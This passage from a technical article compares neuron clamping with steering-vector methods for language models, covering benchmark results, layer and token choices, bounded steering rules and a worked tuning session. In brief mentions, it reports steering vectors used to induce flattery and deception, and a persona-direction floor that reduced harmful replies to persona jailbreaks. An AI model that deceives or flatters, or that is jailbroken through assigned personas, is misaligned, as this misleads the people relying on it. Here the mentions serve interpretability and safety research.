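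The two interventions also differed in where they acted. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos added the vector at every position in three layers but clamped only the last position in one layer. With a 500-token prompt, addition would change 1,500 residual stream vectors and the clamp just one. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos attribute the collapse to steering at every position, which seems right. Testing whether clamping itself helps would require adding the vector only at the last position or clamping at every position.

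The test of fluency was also lenient. Eight tokens are too few for most loops to develop, and one continuation that counted as fluent was ". My (r)response: (". The experiment is good evidence that a small, well-placed intervention can change a decision between two words without making the next few incoherent, but it doesn't show that clamping is safer for a long reply.

### Neurons against directions in CLaS-Bench

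The best evidence comparing neuron steering with steering along whole directions comes from *CLaS-Bench*, because it tests both on the same prompts with the same scoring. It has 70 open-ended questions, such as how to introduce yourself as a medieval knight at a royal banquet, each written in 32 languages, for a total of 2,240 prompts. The researchers steered the model toward each target language on all of them.

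A language detector measures how often replies are in the target language. A judge model rates whether each reply is relevant and coherent, whatever its language. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two.

The neuron method selects neurons that are active mainly in one or a few languages. It takes each neuron's average activation on text in the target language and either adds that average to the current activation or replaces the current activation with it. It can also set the neurons for other languages to zero. The benchmark's main results give a single score for the neuron method, so they don't show how adding compares with replacing. The steering vector is the difference between the mean activations for the target and source languages, and it is added at layer 20. The autoencoder method uses the same kind of difference, but between feature activations.

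The table shows average scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percent.

| Method | In the target language | Relevant and coherent | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference-of-means vector | 83.5 | 85.5 | 84.5 |
| Neurons | 80.2 | 80.0 | 80.1 |
| Autoencoder features | 29.5 | 74.3 | 42.3 |
| Prompt, instruction in English | 54.8 | 88.5 | 67.7 |
| Prompt, instruction in the target language | 53.5 | 90.4 | 67.3 |

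The steering vector did better than the neuron method in 23 languages, did worse in eight and tied in one. Danish, Norwegian and Romanian account for more than half of the total gap. In Danish, the neuron method's replies were nearly all relevant, but only 38 percent were in Danish. Related languages share many neurons, so the model may have replied in a related language instead.

When the target language was Kazakh, the two methods failed in different ways. Clamping or boosting neurons produced Kazakh in 71 percent of replies, but the judge's rating for relevance and coherence averaged only 18 percent. Adding the vector more often failed to change the language at all, with only 32 percent of replies in Kazakh, but the rating was 61 percent.

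Autoencoder features failed mainly by having too little effect. *CLaS-Bench* suggests that the autoencoder reconstructs the residual stream imperfectly, or that its training data lacked some of the languages. The first explanation is doubtful, because the procedure adds the reconstruction error back. The steering strength may also partly explain the low score, since the paper's text names 15 as the best value but its list of settings gives 5.

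Using 5 percent of the neurons (about 23,000 in this model) instead of 1 percent (about 4,600) improved the results slightly. These counts are probably totals for all 32 languages, which would be roughly 720 and 140 neurons per language if divided equally. Even 140 is well above the 50 neurons that Monitor strengthens by default. The text may have stayed coherent, as in Rahmanisa and colleagues' experiments, because these neurons are normally active together.

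The ranking changed in Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model, where the neuron method scored 84.2 and the steering vector 83.1. The neuron method changed the language more reliably (91.3 versus 80.7 percent), but the vector's replies were more often relevant and coherent (92.1 versus 82.1 percent). The researchers appear to have picked the strengths and layers on the benchmark itself, which favors methods with more settings to tune. A lead of one to four points is therefore too small to show that either method is better in general.

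Language is also unusually well suited to steering through neurons, because models have many neurons that respond to only one language or language family. The researchers chose these neurons based on their activity on 10 million tokens per language, whereas a Monitor user relies on how well a neuron's description matches a few words. Neurons for a concept like "empathy" may be harder to find and may have more roles beyond that concept.

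The method used to build the steering vector matters more here than the choice between neurons and directions. Vectors built with three other methods, also added to the residual stream, scored between 15.1 and 48.6 on Llama. Two of the methods used classifiers that separate the target language from the others, and the third used the directions in which the target language's activations vary most. Evidently, a direction that helps recognize a language may not work well for making the model produce it.

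*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) reports that intervening on a small set of neurons kept a repetition-based quality score above 0.97 on average at every strength, while adding a steering vector sharply degraded the text beyond half strength. The two strength scales aren't equivalent, because the two methods may not change the residual stream by the same amount at full strength. Nous Research's *Model Neuroscience*, which describes the same method, reports that amplifying the neurons degrades quality while zeroing them does not. The advantage therefore applies to suppression, which tends to be less disruptive anyway.

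### Does either approach beat a plain prompt?

Users can often get the same effect as steering by prompting the model. Wu and colleagues had a language model write an instruction for each concept, then put it before the user's request. Prompting averaged 0.894 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.239 for difference-of-means vectors and 0.165 for added features. Prompting also improved with model size, from about 0.7 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while the scores for vectors and features barely changed.

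Poor labels explain part of the features' low score, because the concepts came from automatic descriptions of those same features. Choosing features with labeled examples instead made them better at detecting the concept, but their steering score fell slightly, to 0.157. The best steering vectors came from a method that trains one vector to both detect and produce the concept. They averaged 0.543 and scored close to prompting in one layer of the smaller model.

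Bas and Novak found that the results of steering depended on the behavior. They added steering vectors at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4.1 rate from 0 to 100 how well the replies showed each behavior.

| Kind of behavior | Vector | Prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as flattery or deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Types of people, such as pirates or vegan advocates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
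| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Their explanation is that a vector can change how a model speaks but can't retrieve the facts a role requires. The results from prompting show that the model has those facts, so the difficulty is in retrieving them by adding a single vector.

Even where vectors matched prompts on the behavior, they may have reduced quality much more. Across all behaviors, coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, while relevance averaged 44.0 with steering and about 80 with prompting. Bas and Novak describe these as averages over all trials. If those trials include their search over strengths from 1 to 20, the figures overstate the damage at a sensible setting. Their strength curves show coherence falling steadily as strength rises, while the behavior peaks at low to moderate strengths.

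In *CLaS-Bench*, steering scored higher than prompting on Llama, but the prompts were weak. The researchers only added a phrase such as "Respond in German" to the question. With "Respond in English", 3.7 percent of replies were in English, hardly more than the 1 in 32 questions that were already in English. A more forceful instruction, or one in the system prompt, might have closed much of the gap. In Aya, the same short phrases beat both neurons and vectors, with overall scores of 90.2 and 88.9.

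Steering can still outperform prompting when an instruction is hard to follow. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) compares the two methods on seven styles of asking questions. Steering with features matched the intended style better than a prompt in at least five of them, although fluency and formatting got worse at high strengths. Auto Steer also produced more of a requested style than prompting did, but it greatly reduced accuracy.

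For a user who only wants a different kind of reply, a prompt is the sensible first attempt and a baseline that any clamp should beat. But a prompt can't be used to find out what a particular neuron does, which is often why people open a tool like Monitor.

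## Limiting the damage and checking the result

Prompting can't replace steering for a user who wants to find out what a neuron does. At a given strength, the damage depends on which tokens and layers the user changes, whether anything limits the size of the change, and which units the tool selects.

### Which tokens to steer

Monitor lets users steer neurons on single words, which Transluce illustrates with a prompt about two people, Alice and Bob. If a user strengthens neurons for sadness only on the token "Alice", the change reaches later tokens that attend to her name, so the reply should make Alice sad and leave Bob mostly unchanged. Steering the whole prompt would also affect Bob and the user's instruction. The separation can't be perfect, because tokens about Bob can also attend to Alice's name.

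Steering fewer tokens also changes far fewer stream vectors. With a 30-token prompt and a 300-token reply, steering every position changes 330 vectors in each steered layer, steering only the prompt changes 30, and steering a single-token word changes 1.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, start steering at the last token of the prompt and stop soon afterwards, sometimes after that single token. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering every generated token and did less harm to general abilities. The effect could also last through a stretch of reasoning and shape the format of the final answer.

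Zhu and Zhu explain this by comparing steering with prompting. An attention head outputs a weighted average of what earlier tokens contribute. Suppose an added instruction would have weight 3 and contribute 6, while the last token of the prompt has weight 1 and contributes 2. Changing the last token so that it has weight 4 and contributes 5 gives the same result without the instruction, because 4 × 5 = 3 × 6 + 1 × 2. They prove that such a change exists for a single head under certain conditions, with the rest of the context held fixed. The proof constructs a push designed to produce that change, whereas the experiments use ordinary steering vectors, so the proof makes the results plausible but doesn't predict them.

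Zhu and Zhu's results fit Monitor's default of steering only the initial prompt, although they used steering vectors, not clamped neurons. But steering the prompt can distort how the model reads a question, so the choice of which tokens to steer is worth testing. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* treats that choice as a setting to tune, along with the layer and the strength. A tool could also vary the strength from token to token. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) argues that a prompt already works like steering with a different strength at each token.

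### Which layers to steer

*CLaS-Bench* steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards different languages, one layer at a time, with vectors scaled to length 1. At strength 1, steering early layers gave overall scores above 80 percent. Later layers needed higher strengths, and strength 5 worked best around layer 20 of 32. Strong steering severely damaged the text when applied to early layers but not to late ones.

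The length of the residual stream may explain much of this. In this model it is roughly equal to the layer number, so strength 1 at layer 3 is about a third of the stream's length, and strength 5 at layer 20 is a quarter. The settings that worked are therefore nearly the same size relative to the stream. Strength 5 at layer 3 would be 1.7 times the stream's length, which should ruin the text. *CLaS-Bench* instead suggests that later layers store language in a more modular way. Comparing layers at equal relative strength would show how much of the difference between them remains after accounting for stream length.

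Ramp Labs reached nearly the opposite conclusion about late layers, based on its sweep of 1,280 replies from Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. The table also lists strength multiplied by the number of layers steered, a rough measure of the total steering applied.

| Layers steered | Strength | Strength × layers | Degenerate replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 spread-out layers, 23 to 47 | 0.75 | 3.8 | 0% |
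| 12 middle layers | 0.75 | 9.0 | 13% |
| 13 middle-to-late layers | 0.55 | 7.2 | 57% |
| 12 late layers, 35 to 46 | 0.55 | 6.6 | 83% |
| 19 middle-to-late layers | 0.55 | 10.5 | 100% |
| All 38 candidates, 16 to 53 | 0.35 | 13.3 | 73% |

The total push clearly isn't the whole story, because the 12 middle layers tolerated more of it than the 12 late ones.

The two experiments differ in ways that could account for the disagreement. *CLaS-Bench* changed one layer with a vector of fixed length, which becomes smaller relative to the stream as the stream grows. Ramp Labs changed whole blocks of layers and didn't rescale its vectors, but differences between average activations tend to grow with the stream, so its vectors probably didn't become relatively smaller in later layers. The targets also differed. *CLaS-Bench* steered towards languages and found that language-specific information is concentrated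 in the second half of the model, while Ramp Labs steered towards topics.

Ramp Labs says the five spread-out layers worked well because they have global attention. In Gemma 3, every sixth layer can attend to the full context, while the others attend only to the nearest 1,024 tokens. But this setting also steered far fewer layers than the dense blocks. A push added at a local layer also stays in the residual stream and reaches later global layers, so the narrow window shouldn't confine it. Ramp Labs reports that local layers at the same depth did worse, but gives no figures.

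This was a small company test, and its published data contain some inconsistencies. The results table lists Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, but neither is in the sweep described in the text. The design implies 32 replies per setting, but rates of 57, 73 and 83 percent are impossible with 32 replies. All of the rates above would fit 30. The broad pattern, that dense late blocks fail at strengths where a few spread-out layers do not, is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

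### Limiting how far the push can go

A cap or floor changes activations only at tokens where they cross a threshold. Lu and colleagues put a floor under the component along their assistant direction, at the 25th percentile of its values across 912,000 sampled replies, which is roughly the average for the model's default persona. One layer wasn't enough, so they applied the floor to 8 adjacent layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 in Llama 3.3 70B. Harmful replies to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona fell by nearly 60 percent, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. They chose these settings partly using the same scores, so results on a new test might be slightly worse.

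The steered Llama layers were 56 to 71 of 80, a dense late block much like those that failed in Ramp's sweep. Late layers may therefore tolerate a correction applied only when needed, even if they can't tolerate constant steering.

A threshold is only valid for the kind of text it was calibrated on. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that thresholds calibrated on English do not transfer to other languages. If a model's normal replies in some language fall below the English floor, the floor will alter them.

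*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compares a constant push with two rules that act only when the component is below a boundary, such as one between honest and dishonest replies. One rule moves the component to a fixed target. The other reflects it across the boundary, so it ends up as far above as it was below. The table shows all three methods for a boundary of 2 and a target of 4.

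| Component before | After adding 3 | After moving to the target | After reflection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 1.8 | 4.8 | 4 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

On Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, all three methods largely restored honesty and compassion. The constant push reduced general abilities the most and led to the most repetition in long conversations, while reflection preserved abilities best. Moving tokens to a target preserved them nearly as well, except when steering Llama towards honesty. In that case, Llama's activations on neutral text lay around or below the boundary, and this method moves a token just below the boundary all the way to the target, whereas reflection barely moves it (middle row).

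Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, derive the limit on steering strength from examples. They record activations for prompts that show the target behavior and measure a new activation's distance from them in standard deviations. At each token, they steer as strongly as they can while keeping the activation within the distance that covers 95 percent of the examples.

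Along a single direction, this rule is a clamp. If the examples average 4 and 95 percent of them lie within 2 of that average, a token at 1 is pushed up by 5 and a token at 5 is pushed up by 1, so both end up at 6. With several directions, the limit also depends on the rest of the activation. Monitor's quantile sets a comparable limit, but for each neuron separately.

Vogels and colleagues tested six models on three open-ended tasks. Across the tasks, their method corrected an average of 43 to 64 percent of the replies that lacked the target behavior, depending on the model. A difference-of-means vector at a fixed strength of 1 corrected 26 to 41 percent, with slightly lower perplexity. Another adaptive method, which lacked the limit used in theirs, collapsed on a refusal task, repeating text like "Here". The comparison included only two fixed strengths, 1 and 1.5, so tuning a fixed strength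 for each task might narrow the gap.

### Steering only when it is needed

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) checks the prompt once before steering. The method adds a refusal vector at every later token only if the prompt's activations match a chosen condition, such as a harmful request. A condition like this could keep a refusal clamp from blocking questions about Python processes. But results are highly sensitive to the settings, according to the paper, and a single check of the prompt can't detect when the conversation becomes harmful halfway through a reply.

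Later methods check at every token, and Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, also check each coordinate of the residual stream. (They call the coordinates neurons, but these are not the MLP neurons that Monitor clamps.) Their method changes a coordinate only if it meets two conditions:

- In example texts, its values reliably differ between the unwanted behavior and the wanted one.
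- Its current value is more likely under the unwanted behavior.

For instance, if a coordinate averages 3 in toxic text and 1 in other text, with equal spread, the method changes it only when its value is above 2.

Without steering, 6.52 percent of Gemma-3-4B's continuations were toxic. A method that scales the steering at each token by how strongly it detects toxicity lowered this to 3.52 percent. Adding the checks on coordinates lowered it to 0.48 percent, within the same limit on lost ability. The checks helped less when Fereidouni and colleagues combined them with the refusal paper's method to remove concepts from Qwen-3-1.7B's output. The method alone reduced the concepts to 67 percent of their frequency without steering, and adding the checks reduced them to 61 percent.

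### Choosing units by their effect on the output

Labels usually describe what activates a unit, not how it affects the output, so *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives each autoencoder feature two scores. Both use a list of the 20 tokens that the feature's direction promotes most when it is fed directly into the model's final step. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are on this list. The output score is high if pushing the feature strongly makes tokens on the list much more likely after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

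In one model, a layer 8 feature that was active on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Weak steering did nothing useful, and strong steering made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer 22 feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering it at a suitable strength made the model write about "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess", but steering it too strongly still made the model repeat "hair" endlessly.

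The examples suggest why the output score matters. Steering the "primary" feature made the model continue as if it had read different text, whereas steering the "hair" feature changed what it was about to write. Features with high input scores were mostly in early layers and those with high output scores were mostly in late layers, and few features scored high on both.

Arad and colleagues report that dropping features with low output scores made steering two to three times better than the published scores on Wu and colleagues' benchmark. The gain was smaller over their own unfiltered run on Gemma-2-9B, where the benchmark score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (1.9 times) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (1.2 times). The filter also seems to drop the concepts whose features failed, which leaves an easier set. Even so, the output score takes little compute to calculate and clearly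 picks out features that steer better.

In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) measure the effects of steering directly. They generate text with and without a steering vector, run both texts through an autoencoder and compare the average feature activations. One feature in Gemma-2-2B was active on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", but steering with it made the model write the digits of years.

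They repeated this measurement for 50,000 vectors and fitted a linear formula that predicts a vector's effects on every feature. They can use the formula to construct a vector that should strengthen one chosen feature and disturb the others as little as possible. They scored the steered text from 0 to 1 on topic and on coherence, then multiplied the two scores. The constructed vectors beat both feature directions and difference-of-means vectors on 7 of 9 topics. For London, their best score was 0.58, compared with about 0.01 for each of the other methods.

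Chalnev and colleagues tested completions of only 32 tokens and didn't measure unrelated abilities. The vectors are designed to have few side effects, but the main comparison doesn't show whether they damage the model's knowledge or reasoning.

A user can try the same kind of screening on MLP neurons in a tool like Monitor, though nobody in these studies did. Clamping one candidate neuron at a time on a neutral prompt shows whether it makes the intended words more likely.

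### Repetition penalties and lower temperature

In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the experimenters lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.5 and added a repetition penalty of 1.1. Repetition fell and fluency clearly improved, while the tower appeared as often as before and replies followed instructions equally well. Because they changed both settings together, the effect of each is unknown.

A repetition penalty of 1.1 lowers the score of a token that has already appeared from 11 to 10, for example, which cuts its odds against an unused token to 37 percent of what they were. A temperature of 0.5 squares the ratios between probabilities, so probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent become about 78, 20 and 2 percent. The model then picks fewer odd words, which leaves fewer for the rest of the reply to build on. Lower temperature can make loops worse, though, because the most likely token in a loop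 is usually the repeated one.

These settings improve the answer the reader gets, but they don't undo the change to the model's activations. If steering has removed knowledge or shifted the model's opinions, those changes remain in the more fluent text. The settings also suppress repetition, which can warn the user that the steering is too strong, so it is safer to choose the strength without a repetition penalty and add one afterwards. The unsteered comparison needs the same sampling settings, since a penalty can also harm normal text that has to repeat names or numbers.

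### A worked session

Suppose a user of a Monitor-like tool wants replies to customer complaints to sound warmer. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The user collects 40 complaints and 200 factual questions with known answers, then records the unsteered replies to all of them. Before steering anything, the user writes down three limits:

- Average coherence must stay at or above 85 out of 100.
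- The share of repeated three-word sequences must not exceed 0.08.
- The model must answer at least 154 of the 200 questions correctly, which is 6 fewer than without steering.

A search for "empathy" returns 25 neurons. The user clamps each one separately on a neutral prompt and keeps the ten that make warm wording more likely. Then the user raises the clamping strength in steps of 0.25 and plans to stop at the first setting that breaks a limit. A judge rates warmth from 0 to 2.

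| Setting | Warmth | Coherence | Repetition | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsteered | 0.4 | 90 | 0.03 | 160 |
| 10 neurons, strength 0.25 | 0.5 | 90 | 0.03 | 160 |
| 10 neurons, strength 0.5 | 0.9 | 88 | 0.04 | 158 |
| 10 neurons, strength 0.75 | 1.3 | 86 | 0.05 | 147 |
| 10 random neurons, strength 0.75 (average of five sets) | 0.4 | 89 | 0.03 | 159 |

The user rejects the 0.75 setting because it gives 147 correct answers, below the limit of 154. Its replies to complaints are the warmest so far and read well, so someone who looked only at those replies would choose it.

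The drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Sixteen correct answers became wrong and three wrong ones became correct, a net loss of 13. If steering had no real effect, the 19 changes would split about evenly, and the net change would have a standard deviation of √19, or about 4.4. At strength 0.5, five answers got worse and three got better, a difference chance could easily produce.

The random sets show that the loss isn't a general effect of clamping any ten neurons this hard. The user draws five sets because a single one could contain an unusually important neuron. The control is imperfect because the empathy neurons may point in similar directions, which would give them a larger combined push than a random set. With access to the weights, the user could raise the strength of the random sets until the pushes were equal in size.

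The user doesn't try strength 1, and keeps the limit even though the replies at 0.75 sounded good. That leaves 0.5. Because the user picked it using these 40 complaints, they do a final test on 40 new ones and on a few unrelated requests, such as summarizing an article and writing a short program. The user also runs the unsteered model with the instruction "Reply warmly". If the prompted model scores 1.2 for warmth and still gets 160 questions right, the user should reject 0.5 as well and use the prompt.
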